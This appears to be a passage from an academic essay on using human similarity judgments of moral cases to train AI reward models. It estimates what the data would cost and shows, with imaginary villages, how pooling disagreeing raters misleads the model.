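Muttenthaler and colleagues note that similarity judgments cost more than other kinds of human data. But a model doesn't need an answer to every possible question. The 1,854 objects form about 1.06 billion triplets, so 4.7 million answers could cover less than half a percent of them. If reading three moral cases and picking the odd one out takes 30 seconds, 4.7 million answers would take about 39,000 hours. At $15 an hour, that is nearly $600,000, which a large AI company could afford but most university teams could not. It is more important to compare these judgments with the preference comparisons or written reasons that the same money would buy.

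Disagreement is harder to deal with. A reward model could pool people's similarity judgments and learn each person's preferences separately. This makes sense for the imaginary villages of Ash and Birch, where people group cases alike but give opposite verdicts. It fails for Ash and Cedar, where people group cases differently. People in Ash find the lying adviser similar to the man who lies to his sister (6 out of 7), while people in Cedar find the adviser similar to the nurse who neglects a patient. Pooling the two villages' ratings gives both pairs a similarity of 4. A reward model trained on the pooled ratings would extend a verdict on the adviser to both the man who lies to his sister and the nurse, to the same moderate degree, which neither village would accept.

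Real raters may differ in this way too, since the ratings of individual engineering students correlated at only .23 to .29. A designer could use only the pairs that nearly everyone finds similar. That would leave less data, but the model would extend fewer verdicts to cases where many people think they don't apply. Fitting separate weights for each user would keep more of the data, but each user would have to rate many cases first. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that human judgments contain flaws and contradictions, so even a model that perfectly reproduced them might not be what we want. For example, if most raters overlooked the sick child, their agreement that the two thefts are alike wouldn't be a good reason to treat the father like the dealer.
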